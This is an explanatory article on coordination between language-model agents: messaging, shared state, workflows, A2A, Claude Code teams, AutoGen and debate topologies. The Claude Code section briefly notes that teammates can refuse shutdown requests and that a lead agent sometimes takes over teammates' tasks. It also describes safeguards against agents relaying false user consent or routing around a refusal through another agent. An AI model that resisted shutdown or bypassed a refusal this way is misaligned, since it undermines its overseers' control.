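# Message passing between language-model agents, compared with shared state and workflows

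## Three ways for language-model agents to coordinate

Coordinating language-model agents means getting several model-driven programs to finish one job together. Each agent needs some of what the others have found, and the system has to determine which one acts next. Most systems use one or more of three methods: agents send each other messages, read and write a shared store, or run as steps in a workflow that passes the output of one to the next. *PatchBoard* (2026), a design in which agents collaborate through authorised changes to a structured record, groups earlier systems in roughly the same way.

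### What an agent has in front of it

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools, instructions and its own conversation history. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for Codex, the company's coding agent. On each pass, the model either requests a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

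That surrounding software is called the harness. It supplies the tools and, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, manages the context the model sees. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka makes the same distinction between the decision-making loop and the scaffold around it, though he says he uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Every request to the model behind Codex is self-contained and carries the full conversation so far, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. Apart from what the model learned in training, the only information an agent has about the job is the text in its current request. The context window limits the length of that text, which is measured in tokens. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the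 token.

Each agent has its own conversation history. When one agent edits a file and runs the tests, the harness adds the results only to that agent's history, so the other agent's next request doesn't change. This is true even between a lead agent and a subagent, which is an agent it starts for a bounded piece of work. In Anthropic's software, a subagent begins with a fresh conversation, and only its final message returns to the lead agent. The lead agent doesn't see which options the subagent tried and dropped, or why, unless the subagent writes them down. Running both agents on the same model doesn't help, because their shared training doesn't include the work each has done during the task.

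### The same change, three times

Suppose an online shop has a Python function, `price(item)`, that returns a number such as 20.0. Agent A has to change it to return an amount and a currency, `(20.0, "EUR")`. Agent B is writing the invoice page, which calls the function and multiplies the result by the quantity. Agent C tests both.

If B's conversation contains only the old version, B will write `price(item) * quantity`. Python runs that line without an error. Multiplying a pair by three repeats the pair three times, so the invoice shows repeated amounts and currencies instead of a total of 60 euros. C can't tell whether the fault is in A's function or B's page without knowing which interface is intended.

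B has already read the file and has no particular reason to reopen it and check for changes. Even if it did, it might not see the change, because parallel agents often work in separate copies of the code. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends separate copies when the agents' tasks touch the same files.

In the first version A sends a message, meaning a piece of content that one agent addresses to one or more others. A calls a sending tool, names B as the recipient and writes that `price(item)` now returns a pair and that only the first element is the amount. The harness puts the message in B's inbox, the queue where incoming messages wait, and adds it to B's conversation before one of B's next model calls. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, a framework for agents built on small models, write a message as five fields:

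$$m = (\text{sender}, \text{receiver}, \text{content}, \text{timestamp}, \text{type})$$

The type is a request, a response, a notification, or a broadcast to every agent in the group. Most of the trouble in the example comes from the receiver field. A has to recognise that B depends on the function, and if A overlooks C, C gets no message. The content field can also be ambiguous. Programmers know message passing from the actor model, in which processes share no memory and affect each other only through messages, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that messages between language-model agents are natural-language strings without formal types. If A had written only that the price "now includes the currency", B might reasonably have expected the single string "20.0 EUR".

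The second version uses shared state, a store that several agents can read and write. A adds an entry for `price(item)` to a file called `interfaces.md`. B opens the file before writing the call, C opens it before testing, and A needn't know that either of them exists. Srivastava and colleagues define the mechanism by how the store $S$ changes over time:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup U_t$$

Here $U_t$ stands for whatever the agents write at time $t$. Taken literally, a union never deletes anything, so the old description of the function would sit beside the new one. A real store needs a rule for which entry counts. (The blackboard, a store on which agents post partial results for others to build on, has faced this sort of question since the Hearsay-II speech-recognition system of the 1970s.)

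Timing is the other difficulty. If B read `interfaces.md` five minutes before A added its entry, B is working from the old interface, and nothing in its context shows that the file has changed. Either B has to read the file again or the harness has to push the change into B's conversation. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that every framework its author instrumented does the latter: after a change, the central software inserts the complete updated document into the next prompt of each agent that might need it. With a shared file, A does not have to address anyone, but the text still has to enter B's context window and adds to the token cost.

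The third version is a workflow, a set of steps with rules for which step follows which and what passes between them. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) treats it as one central specification that fixes which agents communicate, in what order, and who owns each control decision. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* documents a script format in which `agent()` starts a subagent and `await` holds the script until that subagent has finished. In that format the job takes three lines:

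```javascript
const spec = await agent("Make price(item) return an amount and a currency. Report the new interface.")
const page = await agent("Write the invoice page. Interface of price(item): " + spec)
return await agent("Test price(item) and the invoice page. " + spec + page)
```

B doesn't start until A's output is ready, so B can't have an old version of it. The script can also require A's report to have a fixed shape, with named fields for amount and currency. In Anthropic's system, the harness checks the report against that shape, and the call fails if the subagent hasn't produced a valid report after five attempts. This check catches a missing field, but not a false description in a field of the right type.

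Whoever writes the script has to know in advance which agents depend on which, but the three agents don't. If B discovers that the page also needs a tax rate from A's function, these three lines give B no way to go back to A. A workflow whose roles, order and document formats are all fixed before the run is a standard operating procedure. MetaGPT uses one, with agents that fill the roles of a software company. In a dynamic workflow, a person or a model chooses the steps for the task at hand, often during the run.

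### Who sees the output, and who decides what happens next

Messages and shared state determine how information travels between agents, that is, who sees which output. A workflow mostly determines who decides what happens next, and it still needs some way to pass information, so the three are not quite rival mechanisms. In the script above, the script stores A's report in a variable called `spec` and pastes it into B's prompt.

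The second question has three common answers: a fixed rule, a lead agent that assigns the work and combines the results, or the agents themselves. Each can be used with either path, as the price function shows.

| Who decides that B starts | A's result travels as a message | A's result goes into a shared file |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A fixed rule | The script starts B when A's report arrives | The script starts B when `interfaces.md` changes |
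| A lead agent | The lead reads A's report and instructs B | The lead finds the new entry and assigns the page to B |
| The agents themselves | B reads A's message and begins | B checks the file, finds the entry and begins |

The literature often conflates decision authority with information flow. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes existing systems as depending on a fixed workflow or on a central orchestrator "that decides what each agent sees and when progress is merged". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, separates routing, the choice of which agent acts next, from the larger structure around that choice. But its main classes (centralized, distributed and hybrid) sort systems by both decision authority and information flow.

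The two go together in many systems, but treating them as one makes experiments harder to interpret. Replacing a lead agent with a shared board changes both who decides and who sees what. If the new system does better, the result alone can't show which change was responsible.

A table in Anthropic's documentation of its workflow scripts lists what decides the next step separately from where intermediate results are kept. When the main agent delegates to subagents, it decides turn by turn what runs next, and the intermediate results accumulate in its context window. In a scripted workflow, the script determines the next step and holds the results in its variables, so only the final answer enters the main agent's context.

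*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) makes a finer division, describing a workflow by four design choices. In the price function example, the control graph lists the permitted handoffs, from A to B and from B to C, perhaps with a return from C to either. The message graph shows A's output going to both B and C. The routing rule picks among the permitted handoffs during the run, so a failed test of the currency field sends the work back to A, and a badly formatted total sends it back to B. The state contract specifies who may edit the entry in `interfaces.md`, how the system merges two edits, and where the run can resume after a crash. A designer could change any one of these without changing the other three.

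### Systems that use all of it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature called agent teams that combines several answers to both questions in a single run. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent, teammates with their own context windows, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. The lead creates the tasks and can assign them, but a teammate that has finished its work can also claim the next free task itself. A fixed rule prevents any agent from claiming a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

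If the invoice page is a task that depends on the price function, B can't begin until A's task is marked complete. That mark only allows B to start, so B still has to learn what the new interface looks like from a message from A or from the code. Anthropic lists as a known limitation that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks any tasks that depend on them.

Each mailbox in this system is a file on disk, so sending a message from A to B means writing to a store that the harness later reads. Messages therefore differ from shared state in how readers are chosen, not in where the data is stored. The sender chooses who reads a message, while agents decide for themselves whether to read a shared record.

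Systems commonly combine these approaches. Krishnamaneni and Kurni give the example of a worker that receives its task by message and attaches its evidence to a shared record, while a separate graph tracks completion. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a common hybrid in production that uses a lead agent for the overall job and shared state for the part where agents must build on each other's findings.

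### Four measures

Comparing such systems requires at least four measures. The simplest is task success, such as whether the invoice for three items shows 60 euros, regardless of how promptly A's message arrived.

Elapsed time depends on which agents can work at the same time. The times of agents in a chain add up, while for agents working in parallel, Srivastava and colleagues take the time of the slowest plus an overhead for starting the agents and combining their results. If A needs ten minutes, B fifteen and C five, the three-line script takes thirty. If B started alongside A and received the interface by message, the job could take twenty, plus any time B needed to fix calls it wrote too early. Four equal subtasks of ten seconds with one second of overhead should finish 3.64 times faster in parallel than in sequence, but Srivastava and colleagues report speedups of 1.4 to 2.8 on real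 tasks, where the subtasks differ in difficulty.

Token cost is easy to underestimate because each request repeats the conversation. A 200-character message is about 50 tokens. If B makes thirty more model calls after receiving it, the message adds 1,500 tokens of input across those calls. An 8,000-character interface file pasted whole into the same conversation adds 60,000. Providers charge less for repeated text that they have cached, which reduces the difference in cost but doesn't eliminate it.

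For a fair comparison, Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend keeping the tasks, tools and model access the same, counting failed attempts and retries, and including a single agent with the same resource budget. The single agent is included because teams usually use more tokens, which alone might improve the result.

The last measure, ease of tracing a fault, has no unit as obvious as seconds or tokens. When the invoice is wrong, someone has to find where information about the new interface was lost. With the script, the investigator reads three prompts in order. With messages, the investigator needs to know whether A sent one, and whether B received it before or after writing the call. With a shared file, the investigator needs to know when B last read it, which is recorded only if the harness logs reads. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends giving every task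 an identifier that stays with it through each delegation, so that the records of one job can be put back together. He considers this essential where agents delegate freely to one another, because a failure may pass through several agents before anyone notices it.

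## Messages from one agent to another

In the price example, agent A has changed `price(item)` while agent B is halfway through the invoice page. A sends B the news the same way it reads a file or runs a test, by requesting a tool. The request might look like this:

```json
{"tool": "send_message", "to": "agent-b", "task": "invoice-page",
 "text": "price(item) now returns (amount, currency). Multiply only the first element."}
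```

A's harness looks up the name `agent-b`, adds the text to B's inbox and gives A a short confirmation. A's loop then continues. The message can't affect B until B's next model call. B's model may be in the middle of a call, and the harness can't add text to a request that the model is already processing. Or the harness may be busy running B's tests. When the call or the tests finish, the harness takes the message out of the inbox, labels it with the sender's name and adds it to the conversation it sends with B's next model call.

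On that call, B's model reads the message along with the rest of the conversation. It may edit the invoice page, ask A a question, or carry on as before. To reply or ask a question, B has to make a tool call, because text it writes in its own conversation doesn't reach A. B's message then waits in A's inbox, as A's message waited in B's.

The sender also needs an address it is allowed to use. In *MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a system that can run hundreds of agents, ordinary agents can write only to members of their own group, while the agents in charge of the groups write to each other. If A and B were ordinary members of different groups, the news about the currency would take three messages instead of one.

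### The inbox loop

Wang and colleagues give each agent a queue and a routine with three states. In outline, each agent runs this:

```
repeat forever:
    state = IDLE
    wait until my_queue has a message        # no model calls, so no cost

    while my_queue has a message:
        state = PROCESSING
        batch  = take every message in my_queue
        output = run model and tools on (my_history + batch)
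        # anything that arrives meanwhile stays in my_queue

        state = RESPONSE
        replies = validate(output)
        for each reply in replies:
            put reply in the queue of reply.receiver
```

Suppose B enters the processing state at 12:00 for four minutes. A's message arrives at 12:01. At 12:03 A sends a correction, because the currency comes first in the pair. B reads both messages together at 12:04, so it never acts on the uncorrected version. Reading them together also saves a model call, which is one of the reasons Wang and colleagues give for batching. But B has spent three minutes writing calls to a function that no longer works the way B expects.

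How long a message waits depends on the length $L$ of these processing phases. If all phases are equally long and messages arrive at random while B is busy, the average wait is $L/2$. Uneven phases make it worse, since a message is more likely to land in a long phase than in a short one. With $E$ for the average, queueing theory gives

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{E[L^2]}{2\,E[L]}$$

If half of B's phases take one minute and half take nine, the average phase is five minutes, but the average wait is 4.1 minutes rather than 2.5.

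A harness can check the inbox before every model call instead of at the end of a phase. A message then waits for at most one model call and any tools that call started. But messages also interrupt unfinished work, and an agent that receives frequent messages from several others may rarely complete an edit before a new one arrives.

The validation step catches output that is malformed. It can't tell whether B has understood which element is the amount.

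### Fields and types

Some formats extend the five fields in EFFGEN's definition (sender, receiver, content, time and type) with an identifier that links the message to a task. Agents need this identifier when they share more than one task. If B is waiting for both the price function and a tax function, and A sends only "done", B can't tell which function is finished.

The table compares the format of a Claude Code inbox entry with the message format in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents built by different organisations. The Claude Code format comes from an unofficial page of notes called *multi agent messaging*.

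| Purpose | Claude Code inbox entry | A2A message |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sender | `from` | `role`, which gives only the side: client or server |
| Receiver | The name of the inbox file | The web address that receives the request |
| Type | `type`, such as `task_assignment` | No field |
| Content | `text` | `parts`: text, files, links or structured data |
| Time | `timestamp` | No field, though status records have one |
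| Link to a task | None in the sample entry | `taskId`, and `contextId` for a group of related tasks |
| Identifier of the message | None in the sample entry | `messageId` |

Neither format has a receiver field, because where a message is delivered determines who gets it. The message identifier lets a receiver recognise a duplicate, for instance when a client resends a message that may not have arrived.

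The type field has a longer history than language models. In the early 1990s researchers designed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, so that programs with separate knowledge bases could question and inform each other. FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed later in the decade. Both borrowed from the philosophy of speech acts, on which to say something is also to do something, such as to ask, promise or refuse. Every message therefore names its act. In FIPA-ACL, A's news might be:

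```
(inform
  :sender          agent-a
  :receiver        agent-b
  :content         "returns(price, pair(amount, currency))"
  :language        shop-notation
  :conversation-id invoice-page)
```

If each message has a type, ordinary code can handle some of the traffic without calling a model. It can route a `request` to a free agent, detect when one has gone unanswered, or determine that an `inform` needs no answer. Under FIPA's formal definition, however, a sender may use `inform` only if it believes the content and doesn't think the receiver already knows whether it is true. Other programs couldn't check whether a sender met these conditions, and a language model doesn't even have a list of beliefs to inspect.

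Free text can include information that nobody planned for. A might write, "The first element is the amount. I haven't touched refunds, which may still return a plain number." A typed record with fields for the function's name and return type has no field for the warning about refunds, which might save B an hour. But a program can't reliably extract the return type from a paragraph, and B's model may misread it. One sensible approach is to use types for control, where the options are few and known in advance, and text for the subject matter. Claude Code does roughly this, with plain messages for most things and structured ones for things like shutting an agent down.

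### Waiting for an answer

Suppose A asks B whether the invoice should show a currency code or a symbol. A can wait for the answer, which is a blocking send, or work on something else in the meantime, which is an asynchronous send.

With a blocking send, A's harness makes no further model calls until B replies, so A can't build on a wrong guess while it waits. Waiting takes time but uses no tokens. A long wait can still make A's next call more expensive, because the discount on repeated text lasts only as long as the provider keeps that text in its cache. For teammates that run inside the main Claude Code session, Anthropic's default is five minutes, so if B takes ten minutes to answer, A's next call is billed at full price for its whole conversation.

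With an asynchronous send, A might assume a currency code and keep working, then receive B's answer, "symbol", after writing three functions around "EUR". Similarly, Anthropic warns that the lead agent in Claude Code sometimes starts doing its teammates' tasks instead of waiting for them, and suggests telling it to wait.

Blocking sends can deadlock two agents. Suppose A is waiting for B's answer about the symbol, while B is waiting for A to send the tax rate. Neither will read the other's question until its own is answered. Longer cycles are also possible, with A waiting for B, B for C and C for A. A harness can detect these cycles by recording which agent is waiting for which, or it can set a time limit on every wait. In MegaAgent's loop no agent waits for one particular reply, so this exact kind of deadlock can't occur. But two agents can still sit idle with empty queues because each has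 concluded that the other should act next. They use no tokens while idle, and from outside they look the same as agents that have finished the job.

A conversation can also fail to stop. If each message triggers a model call and the output goes straight back to the sender, A's "Thanks, that's all I needed" leads B to reply "You're welcome, let me know if anything else comes up", which triggers another reply from A. For each reply, the model has to reread the whole conversation. If each agent has 50,000 tokens of history, ten rounds take 20 calls and a million input tokens, before any discount for cached text.

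Making replies a separate tool call helps end an exchange between agents, because the model can then finish its turn without sending anything. A limit on the number of rounds also ends the exchange, but it doesn't guarantee a result. When Wang and colleagues tried an older system called AgentVerse on a board-game programming task, its agents rejected the result in all ten permitted rounds in two of the three trials.

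### Why a delivered message can go unheeded

Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's mailbox file. If the write fails, for example because the disk is full, the sender gets an error. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the write to the file. The `read` field in the inbox entry adds little, because software can set it as soon as it has copied the text into the recipient's conversation.

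Several things can still go wrong after that. B's model receives A's two sentences among perhaps tens of thousands of tokens of file contents, test results and its own earlier plans, and may give them little weight. If the conversation gets too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary that leaves A's message out. B may also understand the message but not see what it applies to. Suppose B wrote `price(item) * quantity` an hour ago and is now fixing the page footer. To act on the message, B has to connect it with that earlier line, then leave the footer and go back.

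A can ask B for an acknowledgement, but a language model can easily write "Understood" without acting on the message. It's better to ask for something B can produce only by acting on it, such as the corrected line of code or the invoice total from a fresh test. That takes more tokens and another wait, so it's probably worth it only for messages whose loss would break something.

### Four kinds of exchange

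The simplest exchange between two agents is a request and a reply. Agent A asks agent C which tests call `price(item)`, C lists them, and A continues working. Each agent keeps its own task and conversation. The reply needs to show which question it answers, especially if A has asked C several at once.

In delegation, the receiver takes over a task and returns a result. The receiver starts without the sender's conversation, so the message has to contain whatever the task requires. Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated government, in which the national leader writes to the minister of health. The leader assigns the minister a role, names the file that must hold the finished policy, and lists three other ministers to work with. The leader also specifies which of them gets the document afterwards, since otherwise nobody would pass the policy on.

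A handoff transfers the whole conversation. Suppose a customer of the online shop has spent twenty minutes explaining a wrong invoice to a general support agent, which then hands the case to a refunds agent. The refunds agent receives the full history and takes over the conversation, and the first agent drops out. The first agent doesn't have to write a brief, which might have left out details. But the refunds agent has to read the whole history, including the parts that don't matter, and no other agent checks its result because none is waiting for it. The lead in a Claude Code team can't hand over its position this way, because the main session stays the lead for as long as it lasts.

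Agents that can't give each other orders can negotiate instead. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) imagine a restaurant's agent that urgently needs ingredients and gets quotes on price and delivery from several suppliers' agents. For negotiation, FIPA-ACL had separate acts for calling for proposals, making a proposal, accepting one and rejecting one. These acts make it clear when an offer is binding, which free text may not, since "Friday should be fine" could be a commitment or a guess.

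Agents with a common goal can argue in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's examples, five teammates each investigate a different explanation for a software fault and try to disprove the others. The idea is that a single agent tends to settle on the first plausible cause it finds. Anthropic expects that the surviving explanation is much more likely to be right, but gives no measurements.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

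Within one harness, a name and a file are enough to deliver a message. A2A is meant for cases where the agents run on separate systems, such as when the shop's agent needs a tax calculation from an agent that another company runs on its own software. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, calls version 1.0 the first stable specification. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) distinguishes A2A from MCP, a protocol that lets an agent use tools. An A2A client delegates work to another agent without seeing that agent's tools, memory, model or plans.

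The client first discovers the other agent, which it can do by fetching the agent's card, a JSON file that the provider publishes on its website at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card describes the agent's skills and how to log in, and it lists the addresses for requests in the provider's order of preference. The client uses the first address whose transport it supports.

The client then sends a message. The other agent, called the server, can answer a simple request with a single message. *A2A protocol*, a guide on Google's developer forum, recommends this for the initial conversation in which a user finds out what an agent can do. For longer work, the server creates a task and returns its identifier. A task normally goes from submitted to working, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the server needs more input or authorisation.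 A task that has ended accepts no further messages, so a follow-up needs a new task, which can refer to the old one.

By default, the call that sends a message blocks until the task ends or pauses. If the tax agent needs the customer's country, the task moves to the input-required state, the call returns, and the client sends the country in a new message with the same task identifier. If the call returned only when the task ended, the client and the tax agent would deadlock, each waiting for the other.

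The operation blocks by default, but a client can set `returnImmediately` to true to avoid waiting. Ghumare thinks this default surprises almost everyone writing their first client, and he suspects it as the cause when calls for long jobs time out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* probably adds to the confusion, because two other passages describe the operation as returning immediately without mentioning the setting.

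A client that hasn't blocked can follow the task in three ways:

- It can ask for the task's current state at intervals. This works almost anywhere but brings news late and wastes requests.
- It can keep a connection open on which the server streams status updates as they occur.
- It can register a web address to which the server posts the updates. This suits jobs that take hours, but the same update may arrive twice, so the client has to handle duplicates.

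An A2A exchange starts with a message, but the server should return the finished tax calculation as an artifact. Under the specification, the server attaches results to the task as artifacts, each with its own identifier, because messages aren't a reliable way to deliver anything critical. A client that loses its streaming connection may miss the status messages sent before it reconnects, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history. An artifact is part of the task record, so the client can still retrieve it by requesting the task again. A large artifact can also arrive in pieces, with a marker on the last one.

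The exception is when an agent answers directly, without a task. The message is then the whole result, and if it gets lost, there is no task record to go back to.

### Peer messages in Claude Code

Claude Code's agent teams don't separate results from messages in this way. When a teammate finishes and stops, the software sends the lead a notice that includes the teammate's final answer. If an error from the model provider ended the teammate's turn, the notice contains the error text. The lead therefore doesn't have to check on teammates and can distinguish one that has stopped from one that is still busy.

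Any teammate can also message any other directly, using the name the lead gave it at startup. Teammates can look up the other members in a configuration file. When the software reads a mailbox, it checks every entry, reports an error for any malformed ones and removes them, and delivers the rest.

A message from the lead agent can restart a teammate that has stopped, if the teammate was running inside the main session. The teammate comes back with any saved conversation and takes the message as its next prompt. This doesn't work after the user closes and resumes the session, because the old teammates no longer exist. The lead may still try to message them, since its conversation still mentions them.

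Some messages have specific types. To end a teammate's work, the lead sends a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or refuse with an explanation. A teammate that accepts finishes its current model request or tool call before shutting down, which can take a while. Before it starts editing, a teammate can send another type of message asking the lead to approve its plan. According to Anthropic, the software grants this approval automatically and the lead never reviews the plan, so someone who later finds the approval in a log could easily mistake it for the lead's judgement.

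A message from another agent doesn't carry the user's authority. According to the unofficial notes, the harness inserts the message into the conversation as if the user had sent it, but Anthropic's documentation adds that Claude Code labels it as coming from another Claude session and not from the user. If A writes to B that the user has agreed to delete the old price table, that doesn't count as the user's consent. Nor can an agent that has been refused an action get around the refusal by asking another agent to do it. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most of the permission prompts and treats approvals relayed by another agent as untrusted. It also screens each message and can block it before delivery.

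## Broadcast, group chat and publish-subscribe

Agent A sent the news about `price(item)` to B because it knew B was writing the invoice page. A may not know that agent D is writing a refunds page that calls the same function. If A tells the whole group, it doesn't have to work out who needs the news.

An agent can message a group in four common ways. In a broadcast, the sender sends the same message to every agent. In a group chat, all the agents see one running conversation, and a rule determines which one speaks next. With a hub, the sender writes to one central agent or program, which passes the message on in full or in shortened form. With publish-subscribe, the sender posts the message under a topic such as "pricing", and software delivers it to the agents that have signed up for that topic.

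### Direct messages and topics in AutoGen

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems, has both direct messages and topics, so it shows what a sender gives up by not naming a recipient. (AutoGen still gets bug fixes and security patches but no new features, VentureBeat reports, because Microsoft is concentrating on a successor called Agent Framework.)

Microsoft's *Message and Communication* compares a direct message in AutoGen to a function call. Agent A sends a message to agent B, waits, and gets back whatever B's code returns. If B's code fails while A is waiting, A receives the error. If A publishes to a topic instead, the call returns nothing. AutoGen discards any reply that a subscriber's code returns, and it logs the subscriber's errors without reporting them to A. To answer, a subscriber has to send a separate message.

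A topic has two parts, according to Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription*. The topic type gives the kind of message, and the topic source identifies the particular case, such as one customer's session or one bug report. A subscription usually links a topic type to a type of agent, and AutoGen then uses the source to pick the individual agent. The shop might have these subscriptions:

```
pricing  ->  invoice_agent
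pricing  ->  refund_agent
layout   ->  invoice_agent
```

If agent A publishes under the type `pricing` with the source `web-shop`, the message goes to the web shop's invoice and refund agents. AutoGen creates either one if it doesn't exist yet. A doesn't need to know about them, and a developer can add a tax agent later with one more line of code. Microsoft calls this broadcast, although a message reaches every agent only if they all subscribe to the same topic. MetaGPT also uses subscriptions: its agents take messages from a shared pool according to their roles.

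### Messages that reach nobody

In publish-subscribe, whoever wrote the subscriptions, rather than the sender, decides which agents need a message. The list above has no subscription for C, the agent that tests the pages, so C is not notified that the price function has changed.

Spelling mistakes have the same effect. If A publishes under `prices` instead of `pricing`, no subscription matches and AutoGen delivers the message to nobody. The call returns nothing, just as it does after a successful delivery, so A carries on. If A misspells the source, writing `webshop` for `web-shop`, AutoGen finds no invoice agent under that name and creates one. The new agent, which has no history and no invoice page to fix, receives the message instead of the agent that needs it, and the log shows a successful delivery.

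The weak point of a group chat is the rule for who speaks next, because an agent that the rule never picks can't contribute, even though it sees every message. Microsoft describes group chat in Agent Framework as a star with an orchestrator in the middle. After each turn, the orchestrator copies the reply into every other agent's conversation and asks one agent to speak. It can pick agents in a fixed order, use a custom function, or let a language model choose.

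One of Microsoft's sample functions has this fault. It should let a researcher speak until it writes "I have finished", and then switch to a writer. But the function converts the message to lower case before searching it for the phrase with a capital "I", so the search never succeeds. The writer receives every message but never gets a turn, and the program reports no error.

Ordinary code could catch several of these mistakes. For example, it could reject messages published to a topic with no subscribers, or report to the sender which agents received the message. Neither check would detect C's missing subscription, since the message did reach at least one agent.

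### What a round costs

If each of $n$ agents sends one message to all the others, a round takes $n(n-1)$ deliveries, because each message has $n-1$ recipients. If one of the agents acts as a hub instead, the other $n-1$ agents each send it a message and it sends one combined message back to each of them, which takes $2(n-1)$ deliveries.

With five agents, 400-token messages and three rounds, the figures are as follows.

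| | Everyone to everyone | Through a hub |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deliveries per round | 20 | 8 |
| Deliveries in three rounds | 60 | 24 |
| Tokens delivered | 24,000 | 9,600 |
| Tokens read, one model call per round | 48,000 | 19,200 |
| Tokens read, ten model calls per round | 480,000 | 192,000 |

The last two rows are larger because each model call repeats the history. With one call per round, an agent reads a first-round message three times, a second-round message twice and a third-round message once. With $d$ deliveries per round, $m$ tokens per message, $R$ rounds and $k$ model calls per agent in each round, the total is

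$$\text{tokens read} = k\,m\,d\,\frac{R(R+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the rounds from three to six therefore multiplies the reading by 3.5. A harness can avoid most of that growth by dropping old rounds from the history, but it may drop something an agent still needs.

The hub's advantage depends on its combined message staying at 400 tokens. If it forwards everything in full, it receives four messages and sends each of the other four agents its own message plus those of the other three. That is 20 messages' worth of text per round, the same as a broadcast, so a hub saves tokens only by leaving text out. One debate format in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) does this with an extra model that summarises each round and adds the summary to every debater's history. Microsoft's group chat is also a star, but its orchestrator copies each reply in full, so it doesn't save tokens this way.

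A hub also reads far more than any other agent. In a group of 100, it reads 99 messages a round, or 39,600 tokens, while every other agent reads one message.

### Debate as synchronous broadcast

In a multi-agent debate, several agents first answer the same question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds the majority answer becomes the final answer. *CARE* (2026) describes the original design, by Du and colleagues, as "round-synchronous" and "broadcast-style". *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) uses this design with three agents and five rounds, and no agent starts a round until all three have finished the previous one.

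The slowest agent therefore sets the length of each round. If agent $i$ needs time $t_{i,r}$ in round $r$, the debate takes

$$T = \sum_{r} \max_i \, t_{i,r}$$

If four agents answer in 20 seconds and a fifth takes 90, the round takes 90 seconds, and the first four wait for 70 of them. Larger groups have this problem more often. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance of a slow call, at least one call will be slow in 41% of rounds with five agents and in 88% of rounds with twenty.

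Agents can also speak in turn, but then the total time is the sum of their individual times. Turn-taking also makes agents less independent. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, and only the first of the twelve turns is independent of the rest. Later speakers may conform to what they have read, which makes a majority vote less reliable. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them always adopt the first speaker's answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

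According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), simultaneous rounds reduce this bias towards early speakers. However, they leave more conflicting answers to reconcile, and they guarantee independence only in the first round, because every agent has read other agents' answers by the second.

### Debating with fewer connections

Every debater has the whole question, so most of the messages it receives are other attempts at the same answer. Researchers have therefore tried removing some of the connections between debaters.

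Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, arranged six GPT-3.5 agents in a ring, so that each read only its two neighbours' answers. Each round then needs 12 message deliveries, compared with 30 when every agent reads every other agent's answer. On 100 algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, the ring scored 66.0% against 64.0% for the fully connected group and used 41.5% fewer input tokens. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, both scored 84.5%, and the ring used 43.6% fewer input tokens. Tokens fell by less than deliveries, presumably because each agent still has to read the question and its instructions. The ring did not clearly change accuracy, since a difference of two points on 100 problems is within the variation between runs.

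*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) presents AgentPrune, a method for learning which connections to remove. AgentPrune gives every connection a weight. On a few training questions, it samples sets of connections according to the weights, runs the team with each set, and raises the weights of the connections in sets that did well. It then deletes the connections with the lowest weights and keeps the rest for all later questions.

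AgentPrune cut input tokens for five GPT-4 agents in AutoGen by 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 36% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Accuracy rose by about one point on each. In GPTSwarm, a system with much heavier traffic, AgentPrune cut input tokens by 68% on MMLU and 73% on HumanEval, and accuracy changed by less than a point. Costs fell by smaller percentages than input tokens. On MMLU in AutoGen, the cost fell only 19%, from $7.54 to $6.09, because the agents wrote almost as much as before.

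GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these accuracy figures may not carry over to current models. Later papers apply the same idea with different methods. *CortexDebate* (2025) chooses during the debate which agents' messages each agent receives. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes whole agents as well as connections. Its best setting cut a weighted token count by 25% across six benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7%. Removing 40% of the agents instead of 20% increased the token reduction to 43%, but accuracy on HumanEval fell by 6.5 points.

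Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran AgentPrune and four similar methods on identical six-agent teams and compared each with randomly deleting the same amount of structure. Over four tasks and five starting layouts, AgentPrune raised accuracy by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.52 for random deletion. AgentDropout did slightly worse than random deletion, with a gain of 0.53 points compared with 0.67. Only DAGP had a clear advantage, with a gain of 1.29 points compared with 0.08.

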